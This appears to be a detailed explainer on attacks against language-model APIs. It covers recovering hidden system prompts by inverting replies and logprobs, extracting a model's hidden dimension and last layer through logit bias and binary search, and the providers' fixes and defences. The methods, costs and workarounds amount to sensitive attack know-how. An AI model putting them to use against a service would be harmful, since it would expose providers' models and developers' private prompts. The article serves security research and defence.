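To recover system prompts, the researchers sent four harmless requests, including one that asked the application to describe itself in 16 short sentences. Such requests are hard for a provider to block because ordinary customers might send them too. They argue that an attacker could clone an application using a prompt that produces similar behaviour, even if its wording differs from the original.

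*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also works from replies, but uses the target model to write the reconstructed prompt. Only a smaller component is trained, which converts the replies into a form the target model can use. This method needed 80% less training data to match earlier methods, and it raised BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping word sequences, by an average of 4.77 points. The paper's tests also show how much the original attack relied on its huge training set. With 15,000 training prompts per dataset, the inverter based on probabilities recovered just 0.05% of user prompts exactly. The inverter originally based on 64 replies recovered 3.99%, although it was given only a few replies per prompt in this test.

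### Following the probabilities through a whole reply

The most accurate results so far on this test come from using probabilities again, and more of them. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) observed that the original attack used only the first token of the reply, although some details of a prompt don't affect the output until later. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only when the model's reply reached the word "fear".

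Collecting every probability at every step would be very expensive, but most of the numbers are redundant. The logits all come from the same hidden vector $g$, so the difference between two logprobs is

$$\log P(i) - \log P(j) = z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot g$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the projection matrix's rows for the two tokens. Each difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in $g$. If $g$ has 4,096 numbers, as in the smallest LLaMA model, then 4,096 suitable differences contain everything that all 32,000 logprobs do. The attacker doesn't need to know the matrix, because the inverter can learn to read the differences directly. In practice the researchers used 100 extra tokens, in case some of the rows were nearly redundant.

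The extra steps made a large difference on Llama 2 Chat:

| Method | Evidence used | Exact recovery | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best direct request for the prompt | one reply | 0% | 32.9 |
| Morris and colleagues | all probabilities at one step | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | 64 replies | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| Nazir and colleagues | compressed logprobs at 64 steps | 51.1% | 88.9 |

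On a separate set of coding prompts, exact recovery rose from 16.9% with the best earlier method to 60.5%. Part of the gain comes from models' tendency to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they answer. With the same inverter settings, the attack was less successful on Llama 3 Instruct (32.6%) than on Llama 2 Chat (45.4%). The researchers tentatively attribute this difference to Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training.

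System prompts are the most likely target of a real attack, but they were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the inverter's token F1 was 38.3 and 34.1, rising to 50.7 and 43.7 after the researchers adapted it with 50 examples from each. At these scores, an attacker would probably learn the subject and some of the vocabulary of a system prompt but rarely get its full text.

### What access the attacks need

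Nazir and colleagues note that OpenAI's API allowed their attack even though it no longer applied logit bias to the logprobs it returned. The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the model output a given token, then subtracts that bias from the top token's logprob to get the given token's logprob. (The paper prints a plus sign here, which doesn't fit a positive bias.) For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that one step requires about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277.

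Even at ten queries per logprob, following a single hidden prompt through 16 steps would take more than 700,000 queries. Training the inverter through the API on two million known prompts would take over a trillion. An attacker could avoid this by training on a different model, but the method transfers poorly. Its token F1 on Mistral 7B Instruct was 37.7, compared with 61.0 for the method based on replies. The attack is therefore most realistic against applications built on open-weight models, where the attacker can download the same model and train the inverter privately.

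The attacker must also reach the hidden prompt through an interface that accepts a logit bias. A developer who calls OpenAI's API directly can set a logit bias but usually wrote the system prompt. The prompt is hidden from someone using another company's application, but that person normally gets only text back. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov therefore assumed access to text alone, which they described as typical of hosted models.

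Two further methods require the model's weights and either its full output or its hidden vectors. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) search for an input that reproduces a given set of logits, and recover natural text of up to 17 tokens without false positives. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) start from the hidden vectors in GPT-2's last layer and recover up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

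| Attack | Needed from the service with the hidden prompt | Needed for preparation | Current availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | all next-token probabilities at one step | probabilities for about two million known prompts | through binary search, on models that still accept a logit bias |
| Nazir and colleagues | several thousand logprobs at each of many steps | the same kind of data for about two million known prompts | through binary search, on models that still accept a logit bias |
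| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | dozens of ordinary replies | replies to about 30,000 known prompts | any API or application that returns text |
| Ye and colleagues | one or more ordinary replies | the model's weights and about 15,000 known prompts | applications built on open-weight models |
| Skapars and colleagues | the output logits | the model's weights | open-weight models, if the service also exposes logits |
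| Słowikowski and Majewski | hidden vectors from the last layer | the model's weights | not through a text API |

Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that removing logit bias from the models that still accept it would block their attack. Removing it would not affect attacks that use ordinary replies, and Ye and colleagues found that common defences gave only limited protection against those. A developer therefore can't rely on any API restriction to keep a password or private data in a system prompt secret.

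## Early 2024: extracting a model's size and last layer

An attacker who can recover every logit for one prompt can do the same for thousands of prompts and learn about the model itself. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues reported using this method to measure the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models and extract the last layer of two. They first thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models' APIs. Earlier attempts to copy a network's exact weights had started from the input layer and worked only on small, simple networks.

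### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter hidden vector, so the logits can't vary independently. Consider a tiny model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, whose projection matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts might produce these hidden vectors and logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
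|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The attacker sees only the logits, not $W$ or the hidden vectors. Each logit for the third prompt is the sum of the corresponding logits for the first two. The logits for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the logits for the first two, because two hidden numbers determine all four logits. The attacker can therefore work out that the hidden dimension is 2.

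For a real model, the attacker collects the logits for $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. (The API reveals logits only up to a shared offset, which the attacker can remove by subtracting each prompt's average logit.) If $H$ is the matrix of the $n$ hidden vectors, then

$$Q = W H$$

The rank of $Q$ is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. It can't exceed the hidden dimension $h$, and it equals $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$. The attacker needs more than $h$ prompts, because with $h$ or fewer the rank is normally the number of prompts.

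Rounding complicates the count because it leaves no column of real data exactly equal to a weighted sum of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far its columns spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In the example they are 12.5, 2.9 and 0. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into small positive numbers, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

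Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open-weight models. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts revealed a sharp drop after the 2,047th singular value, an error of one that makes no practical difference. In a blog post, they attributed the missing dimension to the model's normalisation layer, which rescales the hidden vector just before the last layer. One common type, LayerNorm, first subtracts the vector's mean, which removes a dimension. That explanation may be incomplete because, according to the paper's appendix, LayerNorm normally adds a bias term that restores the dimension, and the attack measured exactly 4,096 for the larger Pythia-6.9B.

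The attack estimated the hidden dimension to within one for five of the six open models. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. The researchers then examined that model's hidden vectors directly over 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions at the default numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than it was built with. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, reproduced the effect in a toy model by confining its hidden vectors to fewer dimensions.

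To find only the hidden dimension $h$, an attacker needs logits for slightly more than $h$ tokens, using the same tokens for every prompt. For a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, this cuts the number of logits from about 100 million to about 4 million.

### From the logits to the last layer

The same data contain most of the information in the projection matrix. In the example, the attacker can put the logits for the first two prompts side by side:

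$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 4 & 3 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left, which the attacker knows, is $W$ multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. With real data the attacker uses the singular value decomposition, $Q = U \Sigma V^\top$, the calculation that also produces the singular values. Keeping only the $h$ largest values gives

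$$\widetilde{W} = U \Sigma = W G$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h$-by-$h$ matrix. Using more than $h$ prompts makes the result more precise.

The logits don't reveal $G$, because a second model with projection matrix $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g$ would produce the same logits as the original, $(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$, for every prompt.

Carlini and colleagues checked the extraction on open models by using the true weights to find the $G$ that gave the closest match, then measuring the remaining difference. The root-mean-square error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

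### Results on OpenAI's models

The research team came mainly from Google DeepMind and universities, and included one researcher at OpenAI. They tested five OpenAI models, the only production models they had advance permission to test. Their paper also lists the APIs for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but reports no measurements of those models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Last layer | Cost of extracting the layer |
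|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | extracted | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | extracted | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not extracted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not extracted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not extracted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures. The researchers published the other three because OpenAI had deprecated those models. The paper says in one sentence that the layer extraction also worked on all five, but according to the notes to its results, the researchers didn't run it on the last three, to keep those weights secure.

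The ada model has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, and its last layer has about 51 million weights. The researchers recovered these weights for $4. They also compared the extracted layers of ada and babbage with the real weights and found errors of about 0.0005 and 0.0007, respectively, after alignment with the best $G$.

The researchers also used the logits to test which type of normalization ada and babbage use. Subtracting the average logits across all prompts cancels the bias term that restores LayerNorm's missing dimension. If the measured dimension then falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm, and if it doesn't, the model probably uses RMSNorm, the main alternative. The dimension fell by one for both models, as the researchers expected from what was known of GPT-3's design.

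### A published estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, also in March 2024. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden dimension of about 4,096 and published the figure. The estimate cost under $1,000 and used nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities, collected between 1 and 19 February.

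Finlayson and colleagues' method differs most in how it handles the small variations in OpenAI's logprobs for identical requests, which may arise because copies of the model run on different hardware. Combining replies from several copies into one set of logits would introduce errors. The researchers assumed that each output had only a few versions and found a way to tell them apart. In every request, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two tokens' logprobs, so the gap identifies the version.

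This leaves room for three new tokens in a list of five logprobs, compared with the four that Carlini and colleagues obtained. The attacker must also repeat requests until one version is complete. For a model with 100,000 tokens and four versions of each output, a full set of probabilities takes about 133,000 requests on average, compared with 25,000 if the API were consistent.

The researchers also showed how to obtain later outputs with far fewer requests. Once an attacker has $h$ independent outputs, every other output is a weighted sum of them, so measuring about $h$ of its tokens is enough to calculate the rest. For a consistent API and a hidden dimension of 4,096, this reduces the number of requests per output from 25,000 to about 1,000. Anyone who had paid for the initial collection could share it, which would make prompt inversion cheaper for others.

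In the data from gpt-3.5-turbo, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and any faulty outputs would add false dimensions. In their example, 504 faulty outputs would make a dimension of 4,096 look like 4,600.

The guess is plausible but not well supported. Faults on that scale would have affected about one output in twelve. Hidden dimensions aren't always powers of two: OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, and two of the four sizes in Meta's LLaMA models aren't powers of two either. In 2025, the same three researchers listed 4,650 as an estimated upper limit. That limit isn't strict, since GPT-2 Small has more dimensions than could be detected from its singular values. The figures that Carlini and colleagues withheld might not resolve the question,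 because they are for other versions of GPT-3.5.

### What the hidden dimension and last layer are worth

A hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's size. From their figure of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models of that width do, including Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B. But the number of parameters also depends on how many layers a model has, and the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. A competitor would learn nothing about the training data or methods, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that the number wouldn't help it improve its own model.

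The last layer gives an attacker more information than the model's size does, but it is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the model. In LLaMA 65B the share is about 0.4%. An attacker can't run the model with this layer alone, because the other layers compute the hidden vector it takes as input.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that learning the layer appeared to have "no immediate practical consequences". They considered the result important because no one had before extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They left open whether such attacks were more dangerous than distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, including ordinary text.

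The two papers suggest some uses for this information. An attacker could compare the sizes of a provider's models, or measure one model repeatedly to find out whether the provider had replaced it with a larger or smaller one. Changes in the last layer after fine-tuning could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. An attacker can also use the data to identify tokens that the model will never rank first, whatever the prompt, and might use these to provoke unexpected behaviour. Neither paper developed any of these ideas into an attack on a commercial model.

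A provider could also make the measurement misleading. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the projection matrix of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers. The added weights were small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions, but they changed the singular values so that the hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024.

Other changes to the logits gave less protection. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B with 8 or even 4 bits each, as many services do to save memory, had no meaningful effect on the attack. In Khilar's toy model, which had 64 dimensions, random noise protected the last layer better than the hidden dimension. As the noise increased from 0.0001 to 1, the error in the extracted layer grew from 0.000003 to 0.036, but the attack still found all 64 dimensions. At the highest level, the noise was about as large as the logits and would have ruined a real model's output.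 *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits with text watermarking techniques to protect the hidden dimension specifically.

### Narrowing down the last layer

The unknown matrix $G$ has $h^2$ entries, but an attacker can rule out many of its possible values. Nearly all current language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so all the hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The projection matrix stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, a many-dimensional oval. If the attacker can fit an ellipsoid to the logits, they can learn from its shape how the matrix stretches space. Only a rotation or reflection remains unknown, because neither changes a sphere, so the number of unknown values falls by roughly half.

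Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the step on Pythia-14M, a very small model, and considered it impractical for large ones. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated what it would cost at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | about $1,000 |
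| gpt-3.5-turbo | up to 4,650 | 10.8 million | about $151,000 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | about $16.5 million |

The number of outputs needed to recover the ellipsoid grows with the square of the hidden dimension $h$, whereas finding $h$ takes only slightly more than $h$ outputs. Computation time is an even greater obstacle because it grows with the sixth power of $h$, so doubling $h$ multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. From timings on dimensions up to 256, they estimated that doing the same for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warned readers not to rely on such a long extrapolation.

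More queries can't remove the final rotation, since a rotated model gives exactly the same logits. Carlini and colleagues suggested that an attacker might instead exploit low-precision storage. If each weight can take only a few values, almost every wrong choice of $G$ would produce weights that aren't allowed. But finding the right $G$ belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general solution, and the researchers didn't attempt it.

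### Why the method stops at one layer

Once attackers know the last layer, they can work out the hidden vector for each prompt, up to the same unknown $G$. That vector is the output of the previous layer, but attackers can't simply repeat the attack one layer down, because the argument about weighted sums holds only for a linear layer and the previous layers apply nonlinear functions. Carlini and colleagues say that even one nonlinearity would break their attack, and that a direct extension to the entire model is unlikely.

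Khilar argues that the obstacle is a lack of information in the outputs, which no better technique could overcome. His toy model adds one nonlinear layer below the last. The layer's inputs vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions. The weights that act on the other 56 make up 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of the layer's matrices, and they can take other values without changing any logit. The number of neurons in the layer is also uncertain, because adding two that cancel each other out leaves the logits unchanged.

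The proportion of hidden weights is 87.5% because the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions. If they varied in all 64, none of the weights would be hidden for this reason. Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic models. The argument also applies only to attackers who want the exact weights, since copying a model's behavior doesn't require recovering weights that never affect an output.

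### Copying the behaviour instead of the weights

Theoretical work since late 2024 has pursued that second goal. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) proved that an attacker can efficiently build a close copy of certain models without logprobs or logit bias, by supplying the beginning of a text and collecting random continuations. They make the strong assumption that a limited set of numbers summarises any beginning and that the probability of every continuation is a weighted sum of those numbers. This holds for hidden Markov models, an older and much simpler type of language model, but they don't show that it holds for transformers.

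A similar assumption about logits fits real models better. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied matrices with a row for each prompt and a column for each combination of a partial response and a candidate next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the prompt and the partial response. The design of the last layer guarantees a low rank only for the logits at a single point in the text, but the researchers found that these larger matrices also had approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

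In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved that an attacker who can obtain the full set of logits for any text can exploit this structure to copy a model's output distribution. The time and number of queries needed grow only as fixed powers of the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. When they ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, the copy produced mostly readable text.

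The proof doesn't yet cover real models, because it requires the error of the low-rank approximation to shrink in proportion to $1/r^C$ as the rank $r$ increases, where $C$ is a sufficiently large constant. In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, the researchers measured a rate of about $1/r^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error would require a rank about 1,000 times as high.

Access to logits makes a large difference in this theory. Golowich and colleagues note that learning even a rank-2 model from random samples of text alone can be as hard as a problem widely believed to be intractable. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out copying a real model from ordinary text.

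## March 2024: how OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, and what still leaked

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published their attack on 11 March 2024. The changes made a model's logits more expensive to recover, but attackers could still do so using logit bias. They could also still learn some facts about a model from its logprobs without using logit bias.

### Disclosure and the fixes

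Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 and built a working version of the attack in November 2023. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several other popular services in case a variant of the attack worked there. They then waited the standard 90 days to give companies time to fix the flaw before it became public. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

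Parts of the method were already public by then. Morris and colleagues described binary search on the logit bias in November 2023. Carlini and colleagues mention that a paper by Hayase and colleagues and Justin Chiu's code library openlogprobs, both from the disclosure period, also used a bias to recover hidden logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues finished collecting their data on gpt-3.5-turbo about two weeks before OpenAI's fix. Delaying publication much longer would probably not have kept the weakness secret.

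Since OpenAI's change, a logit bias still affects which token the API draws but no longer affects the logprobs it returns. In the three-token example, a bias of +3 on C would previously have produced logprobs of −0.408 for A and −1.408 for C. The API would now return the values without the bias, −0.143 and −4.143, but it would still draw C about 24% of the time instead of 1.6%. In a real vocabulary, most tokens are too unlikely to appear in the short list of logprobs the API returns, and a bias can no longer bring them into it.

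Some developers discovered the change when their code stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user described giving chosen tokens a bias of 100 so that only those tokens would appear in the list of top logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user dated the change to about 4 March and noted that the API could now return 20 logprobs instead of five. A reply in *Logit_bias not working as expected* explained that the bias still worked, because the model had answered "B", as the user wanted, although the logprobs showed that "The" and "Option" were more likely first tokens without the bias.

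The details of Google's change are less clear. Carlini and colleagues say only that both companies limited users' ability to combine logprobs and logit bias in a query. They don't say whether Google rejected such requests or, like OpenAI, accepted them and left the bias out of the logprobs. Anthropic didn't need a fix because it had never offered logit bias.

### An earlier fix and a way around it

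OpenAI had already stopped users from combining one pair of features, `echo` and `logprobs`, in 2023. In the extraction attack, each position in a text counts as a separate prompt, so one long request using both features could have supplied data for many prompts.

Carlini and colleagues regained much of this efficiency with the repeated-token method described earlier, which the API changes had not blocked. Each request to gpt-3.5-turbo included about seven tokens of overhead, so with one output token per request, the attack used 2.25 tokens per recovered logit. By their formula, ten repetitions would reduce this to 0.45.

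### Other defences and their costs

Carlini and colleagues' paper discusses a range of possible defences:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | blocks all their methods | users can't promote or suppress chosen tokens |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | blocks their methods | users can't promote tokens |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | makes the attack more expensive | users can't measure the probability of unlikely tokens they choose |
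| Add noise to the logits | makes the recovered weights less accurate | outputs become less useful |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | hides hidden dimensions above a chosen size | the provider must track requests across all users |
| Detect suspicious requests | may stop some attackers | attackers can often evade existing detectors |
| Add a nonlinear step to the last layer | removes the pattern the attack relies on | the last layer becomes much larger |
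| Add false dimensions to the last layer | makes the model look wider | the provider must alter the model |

OpenAI's fix is closest to the third row but less strict, because users can still send both parameters together. Developers can still use logit bias to ban a word and log-probabilities to read the model's confidence in its answer, which are the most common uses of each. OpenAI's help page still documents the full bias range of −100 to 100.

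Removing logit bias would have been more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover a full set of probabilities without it, but they warned that removing it could make an API much less useful. Researchers have used logit bias, for example, to constrain a model's output or imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

Carlini and colleagues were less certain that removing it would be enough in the long run. They suggested that temperature and top-k could also reveal logits if providers let users set them freely. In the three-token example at temperature 2, 1,000 draws would produce about 665 As and 90 Cs. The logarithm of their ratio is 2, and multiplying by the temperature gives 4, the true gap between their logits. This estimate would typically be off by about 0.2. In a real vocabulary, most tokens would almost never appear at that temperature. A much higher temperature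 would make them appear more often, but OpenAI's API caps it at 2.

A list of banned tokens may also have a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. If the returned logprobs reflected the bans, an attacker could ban the five visible tokens, read the next five and continue down the vocabulary. The provider could prevent this by computing logprobs before applying the bans or by keeping the list short. If OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens applied to bans, an attacker could see at most about 305 tokens per prompt, far fewer than the hidden dimension of a large model.

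Noise has to stay the same when a user repeats a prompt. If the API added fresh noise each time, an attacker could send the same request 100 times and average the results, which would reduce the noise by a factor of ten. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested noise that was consistent across repeated requests.

The limit on biased requests relies on an attacker needing more than $h$ logits for each prompt to find a hidden dimension of $h$. If each request reveals at most five logits, a limit of 1,638 requests per prompt would hide any dimension of 8,192 or more. The provider couldn't base the limit on the model's real hidden dimension, because an attacker who found the limit could calculate the dimension from it. The provider would also have to count requests across all users, since an attacker could use many accounts. Storing everyone's prompts to do this would create privacy risks.

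The leak occurs because a single linear layer turns a short hidden vector into a much longer list of logits, so changing that layer would address the cause directly. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with two layers separated by a nonlinear function, with the intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the second layer would need more than a billion weights, compared with about 131 million in the last layer of LLaMA 7B. For 100,000 tokens, it would need more than 10 billion.

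Finlayson and colleagues point instead to existing designs without this bottleneck, including models that process text as bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so the output vector is shorter than the hidden vector of any large model. Byte-level models would also avoid some problems caused by large vocabularies, but the provider would have to train a new model.

### How much the fix raised the cost

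An attacker can find that a model's hidden dimension is 4,096 by sending about 4,100 prompts and collecting the logits of the same 4,100 tokens for each, or 16.8 million logits in total. Extracting the last layer requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary, which comes to 410 million for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| | Bias affects logprobs | No usable logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per logit, best method | 0.25 | 3.7 |
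| Queries to find the hidden dimension | 4.2 million | 62 million |
| Time to find it at 1,000 queries a minute | 3 days | 43 days |
| Queries to extract the last layer | 103 million | 1.5 billion |

The increase is about 15-fold, although the text of Carlini and colleagues' paper gives a rounder figure of ten. Measuring the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 cost $800 before the fix, so by the same ratio it would have cost at least $12,000 afterwards. That would deter many individuals, but a rival AI company could easily afford it. The extra queries also give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

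The leak remains because binary search doesn't need logprobs. It depends only on which token the model outputs, and the bias still affects that.

Better algorithms are unlikely to make up the whole difference. OpenAI's API accepts biases on at most 300 tokens, so each reply picks out one of about 300 possibilities and gives at most 8.2 bits of information. If logits span a range of 100, specifying one to 18 binary places takes about 24.6 bits. An attacker who sees only the chosen token therefore needs at least three queries per logit, compared with the 3.7 that Carlini and colleagues achieved. Their calculation of this minimum assumes that logits are independent and spread evenly across the range. Real logits probably cluster around typical values, and an attacker who exploited that could need fewer queries.

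Attackers can save many more queries on later outputs once they know the pattern that the last layer imposes on a model's outputs. In response to OpenAI's fix, Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that measuring only about $h$ tokens, where $h$ is the hidden dimension, also works without logprobs. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, this would reduce the best method without logprobs from 370,000 queries per output to about 15,000. The measurements used to find the pattern remain valid as long as the provider doesn't change the last layer, so data collected before 3 March 2024 could still have reduced the number of queries needed to attack the same model afterwards.

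### Inferring numerical precision

The March 2024 fix did not affect attacks that use logprobs without a bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that a single request could reveal the numerical format of a model's logits. The longer list of logprobs that developers had noticed in OpenAI's API was enough for the test.

Computers can store a number in formats of different precision. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter formats save memory and can make a model run faster, but leave wider gaps between the values they can represent. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, while neighbouring FP32 values are about 0.0000001 apart.

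To calculate logprobs, the software subtracts the same number from every logit. That number is more precise than the logits, so the logprobs don't show these gaps directly. Suppose a format could store only multiples of 0.25, and three logits were 3.25, 2.5 and 1.75. If the software subtracted 3.9137, it would return logprobs of −0.6637, −1.4137 and −2.1637. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 3.9137 to each restores the original multiples.

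An attacker doesn't know the subtracted number and has to search for it. In a 16-bit format, the first logit can have at most 65,536 values, so there are at most 65,536 candidates for the number. The attacker adds each candidate to the other 19 logprobs and checks whether the format can represent all the results. A wrong candidate might fit one or two logprobs by chance, but is very unlikely to fit all 19.

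Zhang and colleagues applied the method to commercial models:

| Models | Inferred format of the logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | FP32 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 | FP32 |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results. Twenty logprobs would almost never fit the widely spaced values of BF16 by accident, but they could look like FP32 if the software converted coarser logits to FP32 and then changed them slightly before calculating the probabilities. The format of the logits doesn't establish the format of the rest of the model, because different layers can use different formats.

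Leaking a model's precision matters much less than leaking its weights. A competitor would learn a little about how the provider runs its model, and a customer might notice a switch to a cheaper format. A provider could block the method by adding a little random noise to the logprobs, which would make little difference to most users.

Logprobs can also reveal other changes a provider makes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026) proposes monitoring a model by repeatedly requesting a single output token and comparing the average logprobs over time. Identical requests return logprobs with small random differences, but averaging reduces this noise, so a simple statistical test can detect small changes to the model.

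### Signatures that identify a model

The pattern that reveals a model's hidden dimension can also identify the model. In the four-token example from the previous section, the third logit always equals the sum of the first two, and the fourth equals twice the first minus the second. The logits of a model with a different last layer would follow different rules, so an output that broke these rules couldn't have come from the example model.

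Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers saved copies at different stages of training. An output from the copy saved after 120,000 training steps matched that copy's pattern but not the patterns of the copies saved just before and after it. If a commercial model's outputs change but still follow the old pattern, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. A new pattern means the last layer has changed, as it would after full fine-tuning.

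This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has measured the pattern can invent logits that follow it. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues therefore added a stricter test based on the ellipsoid described earlier. Models rescale their hidden vectors to a fixed length, so they can produce only some of the logits that follow the linear pattern.

Suppose all hidden vectors in the four-token model have length 1. The vector (0.6, 0.8) produces logits of 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.4. A forger might submit 0.6, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.6, which also follow the linear pattern. But reversing the last layer gives the hidden vector (0.6, 0.6), whose length is about 0.85, so the forgery fails.

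The researchers applied this test to outputs from four open-weight model families: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to follow the linear patterns of the others, as a forger would. The correct model still gave the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the copy saved just before it.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the ellipsoid as a secret key. A law might require providers to share their models' ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user claimed that a model had produced a harmful answer and the provider denied it, the third party could test the logprobs against the ellipsoid without seeing the prompt or the full model. Forging new logprobs would be difficult because the known methods for finding a large model's ellipsoid are impractical.

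A forger might avoid that work by collecting many genuine sets of logprobs and arranging them so that their most likely tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. Each set would still pass the test separately. The third party could check the sets against a database of everything the provider's models had produced, but such a database might be too expensive to maintain. The third party could also use prompt inversion, because the rearranged sets would imply conflicting contexts.

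The test requires logprobs for at least as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, so a list of 20 isn't enough. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to logprobs, and that it did so only for a few models and users needed workarounds. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that Google had also provided short lists for Gemini 2.0. A provider could also erase the signature by slightly altering the logprobs it returns, so the method can't identify a model whose provider wants to disguise it.

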